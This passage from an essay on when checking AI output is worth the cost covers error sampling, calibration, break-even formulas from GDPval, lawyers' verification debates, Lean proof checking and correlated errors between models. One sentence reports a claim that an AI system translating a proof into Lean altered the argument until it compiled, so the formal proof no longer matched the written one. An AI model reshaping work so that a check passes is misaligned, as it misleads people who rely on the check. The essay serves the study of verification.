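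The easiest pilots to run use questions whose answers the grader already knows. In February 2026 the computer scientist Martin Monperrus tested 29 models on his own biography and found that several, including the GPT-5 family, invented nothing (Monperrus 2026). That result, from one academic's life, is weak evidence of how a model would do with less documented people. He also tested models as graders. The best scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged statements that were false with the share of false statements that the grader flagged. An automatic grader of that quality could do a first pass over a large sample, and a person could then regrade some of its verdicts.

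Errors also need to be weighted by the damage they do. Suppose one model makes seven errors in 50 outputs, each doing damage of 0.2, and another makes two, each doing damage of 5. The average damage per output is 0.028 for the first model and 0.2 for the second, so the model with fewer errors does about seven times as much harm. Some benchmarks already treat serious errors separately. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey and gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

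Finally, a small sample can only support a loose estimate. Suppose the grader finds no errors in 30 outputs. If the true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − e) multiplied by itself 30 times. The usual upper limit is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-e)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx 0.095$$

If a user checks 30 outputs and finds no errors, the model's error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. When a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To show that the error rate is below 1 percent, the user would need about 300 outputs without an error.

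If there are some errors, the Wilson interval gives a range that works reasonably well for small samples. With an observed error rate r in n outputs, and z equal to 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, it is

$$\frac{r + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Finding six errors in 30 outputs gives an estimated error rate of about 10 to 37 percent, and finding 60 in 300 narrows the range to 16 to 25 percent. A pilot of 30 outputs is often enough to decide whether to use the model, for example when the model would be worth using at any error rate below 40 percent.

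This method can easily miss rare, severe errors. If one output in 200 contains an error that does damage of 100, the average damage is 0.5 per output, which could easily cancel the benefit. Yet a sample of 30 outputs has an 86 percent chance of containing no such error. Where one mistake could be ruinous, the user also has to consider errors that didn't appear in the sample, and might deliberately test the cases that seem most dangerous. Those results belong in a separate tally, because they would distort the estimate for ordinary work.

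### Whether stated confidence helps

A single error rate doesn't show which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. If the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, users could check only the answers with low confidence.

A model's stated confidence can be tested for calibration and for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it assigns 80 percent confidence are correct. A model that is right 75 percent of the time and assigns 75 percent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. A model that assigns 99 percent to its right answers and 95 percent to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a user who noticed the pattern could sort them perfectly.

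The evidence on calibration is mixed. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions for which models give a confidence score with each answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that the leading models of the time had low accuracy and poor calibration, and often gave wrong answers with high confidence. This contrasts with the earlier finding that larger models could estimate their chances of being right fairly well on multiple-choice questions.

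Part of the conflict may arise because the organisers accepted a question only after leading models had failed it. A perfectly calibrated model that is 80 percent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions would get about 20 wrong. On a test made up of only those 20 questions, it would be 80 percent confident and never right. Newer models that weren't used to select the questions should be affected less, but hard questions in general tend to make models look more overconfident than everyday ones do.

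AA-Omniscience offers more recent but cruder evidence. Its prompt tells models to answer only when confident, so answering indicates confidence. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon failed to get about 41 right, and on about 37 of those it withheld an answer or gave a partial one. Fable did so on only 10 of the 32 it didn't get right. Someone deciding what to check can therefore learn much more from the fact that Carbon answered than from the fact that Fable did. Carbon may have declined some questions it would have got right, but the test can't show how many.

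A user can test stated confidence in the same pilot by asking the model for a percentage with each answer and hiding it from the grader. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, with 4 of the errors among the 50 most confident answers and 16 among the 50 least confident. The Wilson ranges for the error rate are about 3 to 19 percent for the confident half and 21 to 46 percent for the other, so stated confidence helps predict which answers are wrong. Checking only the less confident half would cover 80 percent of the errors with half the effort, but would leave 4 errors in the 50 unchecked answers. If the model had claimed to be 99 percent sure of those 50, its later claims of 99 percent would be better read as closer to 92 percent.

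## Deciding whether to ignore, check or trust an answer

A user who knows roughly how often a model is right can ignore an answer, check it, or use it unchecked. Kuhle worked out when each choice is best for readers of research papers whose authors vary in reputation. The algebra doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it also applies to a model's answers.

### A rule with two cut-offs

Let p be an answer's reliability, meaning the chance that it is right. As before, a right answer is worth V to someone who uses it, a wrong one does damage D, and checking costs c. If the check catches every error, the three choices are worth

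$$\text{ignore: } 0 \qquad \text{check: } pV - c \qquad \text{trust: } pV - (1-p)D$$

Checking is better than ignoring when pV is more than c, which means p is above c/V. Checking is better than trusting when c is less than the damage that checking prevents, (1 − p)D, which means p is below 1 − c/D. The reader should therefore ignore answers with a reliability below c/V, trust those above 1 − c/D, and check the ones in between.

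Suppose a shop owner asks a model to find tax deductions she has missed. Claiming a valid one is worth 10, claiming an invalid one costs her 40, and having her accountant check one costs 4. She should ignore the model's suggestions if fewer than 40 percent are valid, have them checked if between 40 and 90 percent are valid, and trust them if more than 90 percent are valid. At 30 percent, for example, checking a suggestion is worth 3 − 4 = −1 on average and trusting it is worth 3 − 28 = −25. At 70 percent, checking is worth 3 and trusting is worth −5. At 95 percent, checking is worth 5.5 and trusting is worth 7.5.

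A higher fee brings the two cut-offs closer together. They meet when c reaches VD/(V + D), which is 8 in this example. The reliability at that point is D/(V + D), or 0.8. If the accountant charges more than 8, the owner should never check. She should ignore suggestions that are less than 80 percent reliable and trust the rest. A check is most useful when using an answer and ignoring it have the same expected value, which happens here at 80 percent. The expected gain and expected loss from claiming are then both 8, so even a perfect check is worth only 8, the loss it removes.

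This limit is always lower than both V and D, so checking is rarely worthwhile when errors do little damage. If an invalid claim cost the owner only 2, the limit would be about 1.7, and she should claim, without checking, anything with more than a one in six chance of being valid. If it cost 400, the upper cut-off would rise to 0.99, but the lower cut-off would stay at 0.4 because a perfect check prevents the damage.

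Real accountants miss things. If a check catches an error with probability q, checking is worth pV − (1 − p)(1 − q)D − c, as in the earlier formula for net value, and the cut-offs become

$$\frac{c + (1-q)D}{V + (1-q)D} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{c}{qD}$$

If the accountant catches three quarters of the invalid deductions, the owner should check only suggestions that are between 70 and about 87 percent reliable. The highest fee worth paying falls from 8 to 6, and with an accountant who catches half, it falls to 4, the current fee. Most of the change in the range worth checking is at the lower end. A suggestion that is 60 percent reliable was worth 2 with the perfect check and is worth −2 when the check misses a quarter of the errors. People who know that their checks miss errors should discard more doubtful answers, even though they may feel they should check them more often.

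The owner doesn't need to know p exactly. A pilot with six errors in 30 outputs puts the model's reliability between about 63 and 90 percent. With the perfect check, almost all of that range falls between the cut-offs, where checking is the best choice, so she can start checking without running a larger pilot. With the leaky check, ignoring, checking or trusting could each be best within that range, so a larger pilot might be worth the effort.

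Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what else the checker could be doing. Kuhle calculates what the checker gives up by multiplying the attention a check takes by the value of that attention elsewhere. A ten-minute check therefore means giving up more on a busy day, and a reader with more text to get through should check a narrower range of it.

### When a person could do the work instead

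Ignoring an answer is worth zero only if the reader can do without one. Someone who has to deliver a report by Friday must write it themselves if the model's draft is no good, so what matters is whether asking the model first saves time.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 work tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of them, OpenAI had other experts compare a model's work with a human professional's, without labels. The study then estimates how long a task would take a professional who asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let M be the model's running time, R the review time, H the time the task takes unaided, and w the model's win rate against the human. The expected time is

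$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

This is less than H only if

$$w > \frac{M+R}{H}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. On average, the tasks took 404 minutes to do unaided and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, so it needed about 4.5 minutes. Its break-even win rate was therefore (109 + 4.5)/404, or about 28 percent. Users would have lost time with a model that won less often, even if it wrote as quickly as GPT-5.

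| Model | Win rate | Raw speed | Try once, then do it yourself | Keep trying until it is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage shrank to 1.12-fold once checking and redoing its work were counted. Running the model and reviewing its output took 113.5 minutes, and 61 percent of the time the professional then had to do the 404-minute task anyway. The average total was about 360 minutes, a saving of 44. GPT-4o was more than three times as fast as GPT-5 but won so rarely that its users would have needed about 464 minutes. The break-even win rate is slightly lower for money than for time, at about 24 percent, because a task cost $361 to do and $86 to review.

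The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success, so the break-even point doesn't change and repetition only magnifies the gain or loss. Patwardhan and colleagues think this understates the models' usefulness, because people improve their prompts and get quicker at reviewing. But a model that fails a task once may well fail it again. If GPT-5 could never do the 61 percent of tasks it lost, a second attempt at each of them would raise the average time to about 429 minutes, which is longer than working unaided.

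*The Futzing Fraction* (2025), a programmer's blog post, uses nearly the same formula but adds the time spent writing the prompt. In its example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand, and each attempt with the model takes 5 minutes to prompt, 1 to run and 5 to check. The model therefore saves time only if more than about 24 percent of attempts succeed. If it takes three attempts to get a success, the model saves about a quarter of the time, but if it takes five, using the model is slower than working by hand.

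The post also explains why people misjudge whether using a model saves them time. They easily forget a failed ten-minute attempt, but a prompt that saves four hours feels like a jackpot, so they may not notice that it came after six hours of failures. Its remedy is to decide in advance how many minutes to spend on the model before giving up.

Break-even accuracy depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. *LLM verification* (2025) classes a sudoku solution as quick to check, along with whether code passes a specific test. Checking whether code meets its full specification takes a long time.

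In the worst case, checking means doing the task again. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of a model that copies one number from a particular table in each of many PDFs. To check a number, someone has to open the PDF, find the table and read the same cell. R is then as large as H, so the break-even is 100 percent and checking every answer never saves time. The only sensible choices are to trust the number or look it up without the model.

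### Newer models and the limit set by review

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9 percent of GDPval comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.3 percent. These figures should be comparable with the GPT-5 figure, which also appears to count ties, since Aigazine gives GPT-5 38.8 percent for wins and ties together. The later scores in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* can't go into the formula because they are Elo ratings, which rank models against each other and don't show how often a model matches a person.

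With GPT-5's running time, a win rate of 84.9 percent reduces the expected time to about 175 minutes, which is 2.3 times as fast as working unaided. But better models may be slower. Briefly's *OpenAI says its new GPT 5.2 set a 'new state-of-the-art score'* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.2 did the tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts, so a run could take up to 37 minutes. A run that long would reduce the speed-up to about 1.95 times and raise the break-even win rate to 36 percent, unless the professional can do something useful while waiting.

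Either way, GPT-5.5 is well above break-even on these tasks. Review time is the remaining limit, because even a model that took no time and never failed would leave 109 minutes of reviewing. The speed-up therefore can't exceed 404/109, or about 3.7. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5.5's speed-up from 2.3 to about 3.4, almost as much as eliminating all its remaining failures would.

Someone could also trust the output without reviewing it. This saves 109 minutes per task, but 15.1 percent of the time it lets through a failure that does damage equivalent to D minutes of work. A reviewer would instead have spent 404 minutes redoing the task. Reviewing is better if 0.151 × (D − 404) is more than 109, which means D is above about 1,130 minutes, or 19 hours. For GPT-5 the threshold was under 10 hours. As models improve, it becomes reasonable to leave more low-stakes work unreviewed.

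Businesses seem to find the newer models worth using. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), business users send three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier, and larger gains on GDPval are associated with faster growth in use. This is only indirect evidence that the models save time, because people may not notice when a tool slows them down.

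### How far to believe the time figures

The biggest uncertainty is what counts as good enough. The formula counts any work that loses to a human expert's as useless, but when other experts graded GPT-5's losing entries, they called only about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23 percent of the ratings the grader preferred the model's work after all. For someone who only needs acceptable work, GPT-5's effective win rate would be about 82 percent and its speed-up about 2.2 times. By that standard, the problem of a high break-even point would have been largely solved in 2025.

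Other simplifications favour the models. The formula leaves out the time spent writing the prompt, and GDPval's prompts are detailed. If writing one took an hour, the win rate GPT-5 needs to break even would rise to 43 percent, which is above its actual win rate. When the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The tasks also exclude work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people.

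Users may also lose time even when the averages suggest a saving. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so the model fails most often on the tasks that take longest to redo. Suppose one task takes 100 minutes and has a 60 percent win rate, and another takes 708 minutes and has an 18 percent win rate. Their averages match GPT-5's, at 404 minutes and 39 percent. But trying the model first on both takes about 424 minutes per task on average, so the user loses time. It would be better to use the model only for the short task.

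The review time is a rough guess, taken from graders who were comparing two pieces of work on a task they had never seen. A professional who already knew the task might review faster, but wouldn't have a human version to compare with the model's. The formula also assumes that the review is perfect, but expert graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time.

Rare catastrophic failures matter most, because one can cancel the time saved on hundreds of tasks. About 3 percent of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, which works out to roughly one in every 55 outputs. If reviewers missed a tenth of these, one would get through in about every 550 tasks. GPT-5 saved 44 minutes per task, so the saving would disappear if each missed failure did damage equal to more than about 400 hours of work. The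 study doesn't include this damage, but it also doesn't include the experts' own catastrophic failures.

A high win rate on GDPval doesn't carry over to every kind of professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on harder tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scores 12 percent. If 12 percent of outputs were usable, a model would save time only where prompting and reviewing took less than 12 percent of the time needed to do the work without it.

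### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers have argued most sharply about whether checking cancels the benefit. Yuvaraj argues that it often does. He points out that nothing ties AI tools' output to reality and that users can't see how the tools produced it. Lawyers have overriding duties of honesty and must not mislead a court, so they have to check the output by hand. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his definition of net value as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of manually checking for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

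Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, expects the work of checking AI output to keep up with the gain from using it. His reason is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients and the more important checking becomes.

A lawyer's duties rule out trusting an answer without any review. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists what she can do instead when checking takes a lot of work. She can decline the task, do it without the tool, or use the tool only for the parts she can check. She can also check everything, even if that means redoing the work, or check what she can, accept the risk on the rest and certify the filing as her own responsibility. In the tax example, a rule like this would leave the shop owner 2 worse off on every suggestion that is 95 percent reliable, because checking is worth 5.5 and trusting is worth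 7.5. Checking would still be much better than ignoring the suggestion.

High stakes alone can't produce the paradox. They are a reason to check, but they don't make a given check take longer, and the value of a perfect check, pV − c, doesn't depend on D. For the gain to disappear, important work must also take longer to check, or better models must make errors that take longer to find. On the GDPval figures, raising the win rate from 39.0 to 84.9 percent saves about 185 minutes of redoing per task, so the review would have to grow from 109 to 294 minutes to cancel that saving. Subtle errors do take longer to find, but Yuvaraj gives no timings that show so large an increase.

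LLRX gives the example of a model that does legal research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer must check that each case exists and supports the point, which LLRX guesses could take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation.

The GDPval formula overstates the time lost to errors here, because a lawyer wouldn't redo ten hours of research over one bad citation. A study Yuvaraj cites found that legal AI tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. If a quarter of the citations fail, and replacing each one takes 24 minutes (a twenty-fifth of the ten hours), checking and repairing take 630 minutes, half an hour longer than working unaided. If each check takes only 10 minutes, the total is 400 minutes and the lawyer saves a third of the time. The lawyer breaks even at 18 minutes per check, so whether there is a paradox depends on a difference of a few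 minutes per check, and neither side has measured how long a check takes.

Lawyers can't safely cut review time below 18 minutes by checking only that a case exists. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that such a shallow review may miss errors, as may accepting the model's explanation of why a case is relevant. It suggests that tools could still cut review time by separating easy citations from those that require a lawyer to read the case closely.

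Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practising lawyer's reply, objects that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. This is a good point, and it also applies to GDPval's formula, which leaves out the time spent reviewing human work. If that review also takes 109 minutes, the human baseline rises from 404 to 513 minutes, and GPT-5's break-even drops from 28 to 22 percent.

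Slaw's other main argument is that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page. This would matter even more, because if repairing a failed draft took less than about 72 percent of the time it takes to do the task from scratch, using GPT-5 would save time even if every draft needed repair.

The best defence of the paradox is in a comment under Slaw's essay, from a lawyer with more than three decades in practice. A lawyer can spend a long time looking for an invented case before concluding that it doesn't exist, and may have to redo the research to be sure that the model left out no important case. The break-even then approaches 100 percent, as it did for the numbers in the PDFs. Yuvaraj is probably right about this kind of work but wrong about legal work in general, because a lawyer who asks for a plainer version of her own letter can check the result by reading it.

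### Checking as the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from one profession to the whole economy. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making it cheaper to automate a task, they argue, but human time and experience limit how cheap it can be to check. They write the cost of checking a task as

$$c_H = \text{wage}(S)\cdot\frac{t}{S}$$

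Here t is how long it takes for an error to become apparent, which may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. S is the checker's experience. Experienced checkers need less time but charge more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive with experience.

Catalini and colleagues then define the "measurability gap" as the share of all tasks that machines can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can check for less than the checking is worth. They expect this gap to widen. They say people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because anyone can check those in seconds. The danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

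The GDPval figures support part of this, since making generation instant would raise GPT-5's speed-up only from 1.12 to 1.14. Justin Curl, a law student at Harvard, similarly argues that the speed at which judges resolve disputes and lawyers understand contracts limits how much AI can accelerate legal work without weakening oversight.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that companies will knowingly use unchecked output because other people bear part of the damage. Suppose the shop owner's numbers apply to a company, but it pays only 10 of the 40 in damage from a wrong answer. Its upper cut-off falls from 0.9 to 0.6. At a reliability of 0.75, trusting an answer is worth 5 to the company and checking it only 3.5, so it doesn't check. When everyone's losses are counted, trusting is worth −2.5. Making the company liable for the full damage would raise the cut-off back to 0.9.

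The supply of good checkers may also shrink, because AI is taking over some of the routine work that taught juniors to spot errors. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray cites the paper's figure that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16 percent. If that continues, there will be fewer experienced checkers later, though a fall in employment now doesn't show how well people will check in ten years.

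The theory's weakest assumption is that checking stays slow. Catalini and colleagues count a check as automated work once people turn it into a measurement, such as an automatic software test, so the work left to humans is hard to check partly by definition. But software that checks proofs line by line has already made one very demanding kind of checking easy. In Kuhle's model, people check a wider range of work whenever the attention a check takes falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing.

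Catalini and colleagues also treat unchecked machine work as contributing nothing to useful output, which is too pessimistic if the work is reliable enough. The shop owner gets more from a 95 percent reliable suggestion by trusting it than by paying to have it checked. But she knows the suggestions are 95 percent reliable only because someone checked a sample of them. If she stops checking altogether, she won't find out when a new model or a change in the tax rules makes that figure wrong.

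## Choosing a check and deciding how much to check

The shop owner had only one check, an accountant with a fixed fee and a fixed chance of catching an error. Most people can choose from several checks, which take very different amounts of time or money, and each catches only some kinds of error. The table below starts with the most conclusive check.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What can still be wrong | Cost |
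|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | Any gap or false step in the proof | The formal statement may not be the intended one | Computing time, plus an expert's reading of the statement |
| Recomputing from the original data | Slips in calculation | The data, or a method used both times | Seconds, or as long as the task itself |
| Running code against tests | Failures on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, and requirements the tests misread | Seconds to run, longer to write |
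| Opening the cited source | Invented sources and misquotations | The source itself, and anything the model left out | Minutes per citation |
| Reading by an expert | Nothing for certain, but an expert may spot any kind of error | Whatever the expert misses | An expert's time |
| Asking a second model | Nothing for certain | Errors that both models make | Almost nothing |

A check's catch rate depends partly on which errors the generator tends to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Checking only the last digit takes a second and rejects 138 but accepts 137. If wrong answers had random last digits, this check would catch nine errors in ten. But a generator that mostly slips when carrying tens would produce errors like 137, and the check would catch almost none of them. Redoing the whole calculation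 takes longer but catches both kinds of error.

Software tests have the same weakness. A function that counts working days could pass a dozen tests and still be wrong about every public holiday, because none of the tests included one. If the model that wrote the function also wrote the tests, it may have left holidays out of both. It is safer for a person to write at least some of the tests, based on what the code is for.

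Opening a cited source shows whether it exists and supports the claim. But the source may be wrong or out of date, and other sources may disagree with it. Experts are more likely to notice what is missing, but they also disagree with each other, as GDPval's graders did. It usually makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since code that doesn't compile needs no expert review.

### Proof checking, the near-perfect case

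*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer does the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

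On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

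Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. This is reassuring because Lean itself has had a bug that threatened its reliability.

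Software can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, shows how easily this goes wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

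That mistake would soon be noticed, because Lean wouldn't accept any proof of the false statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse, because Lean then accepts the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't confirmed the main result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

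Sometimes the weaker statement is good enough. OpenAI also announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider read the formal statement to see what Lean had verified. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that it correctly states the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

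Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis is an easier case because Mathlib already had the definitions it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, by contrast, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

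A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They say this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

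Formal proofs used to take people a great deal of work. According to Hales, the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Compiling them took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent to Xena's author after an ordinary computer ran out of memory. The human work is now mostly reading the theorem's statement.

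### What an imperfect check leaves behind

No tool can verify biographies or contract summaries the way Lean verifies mathematical proofs, so most checkers miss some errors and reject some correct claims. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a checker catches 70 percent of the errors but mistakenly discards 5 percent of the correct claims. She removes 14 wrong claims and 4 correct ones, which leaves 82 claims, of which 76, or 93 percent, are correct.

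If a right claim is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −2, the unchecked list is worth 80 − 40 = 40 and the checked list is worth 76 − 12 = 64. The check is therefore worth doing if it takes effort worth less than 24 in total, or 0.24 per claim.

The same check can make the list worse when the model makes fewer errors. If only 2 of the 100 claims are wrong, the checker on average catches 1.4 errors and discards 4.9 correct claims. This lowers the list's value from 94 to 91.9, even without counting the effort of checking. With these payoffs, discarding every claim the checker doubts lowers the list's value whenever the model's error rate is below about 3.4 percent.

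The problem is that most of her doubts are now mistaken. Let e be the model's error rate, s the share of errors that the checker flags, and r the share of correct claims that she flags. The share of flagged claims that really are wrong, which Gutiérrez gives in a more general form, is

$$\frac{es}{es + (1-e)r}$$

Of the claims a checker flags, 78 percent are actually wrong when the model gets 20 claims in 100 wrong, but only 22 percent are when it gets 2 in 100 wrong. With the better model, she should therefore look up each flagged claim before discarding it, which is manageable because she flags only about 6 claims in 100.

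Adding checkers also increases false alarms. Suppose no checker can detect 5 of the 20 errors, as in the earlier example of a shared blind spot. Each checker independently catches 70 percent of the other 15 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 80 correct claims. On average, one checker leaves 9.5 errors and wrongly flags 4 claims, two leave 6.4 and wrongly flag 7.8, and three leave 5.4 and wrongly flag 11.4. The third checker therefore removes about one more error and adds nearly four false alarms.

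A check has to be much stricter when right answers are rare. In the earlier example of the discovery loop that Avestimehr and colleagues analyse, each round produced 500 invalid candidates. Suppose the users want no more than a tenth of the newly accepted results to be wrong. While each round also finds 100 new valid results, the verifier can accept at most one invalid candidate in 45. Once a round finds only three, the limit is one in 1,500. Few checks other than formal proof checking are that strict.

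### Why a second model often misses the same errors

Asking another model whether an answer is right takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but this check is less useful when both models make the same mistakes, as they often do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on questions with more options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer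 on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed.

Some of this agreement may be due to certain wrong options being more plausible, rather than to similarities in the models' training. The cause doesn't matter to someone using one model to check another.

These shared errors can make a second model a much weaker check. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors were independent and random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98 percent of the time, and disagreement would expose 93 percent of the first model's errors. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12 percent of questions, instead of the 4 percent that independence implies, and choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of those. An answer they agree on is then right only 91 percent of the time, and disagreement exposes only 64 percent of the first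 model's errors. The second model is still a useful check, but anyone who assumed independence would put the risk of error in an agreed answer at 2 percent instead of 9 percent.

Being wrong together on 12 questions in 100 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better and was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, barely more than the 92 percent they averaged individually.

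To measure how much evidence a panel provides, Hossain and colleagues convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, that number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The main panel had ten judges built from five smaller models. Its correlation was 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. At a correlation of 0.56, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than two. The formula describes how much the panel's average error rate varies by chance, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

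Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied, but it doesn't always make it more accurate. The researchers' panel of six leading models and five smaller ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. It scored 91.5 percent on the dataset where the three leading models scored 93.3. On a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the panel scored 71.3 percent to their 68.0.

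Models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, on average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user couldn't tell which one.

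Switching to a different kind of automatic judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

Shared errors also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues used models as graders and found that each overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Someone who uses an automatic grader in a pilot should therefore check by hand some of the answers it marks correct, not just those it marks wrong.

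What the user asks the second model to do also matters. In more than ten million trials, Kawada and Kellis gave 12 models proposed answers and found that the models most readily accepted the errors they were already inclined to make. Some models correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it, then used it anyway when asked to solve the problem. On one set of logic problems, they adopted 93 to 100 percent of the answers they had rejected. Asking the second model whether the draft is correct, and acting on its verdict, is probably safer than asking it to improve the draft.

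A second model is most useful when it has evidence that the first one lacked. Gutiérrez lists new sources, tools, human expertise and formal checks as ways to reduce the errors that both models miss. For example, a model that opens a scientist's web page can correct a date of birth that every model gets wrong from memory.

### Whether a model's explanation exposes its errors

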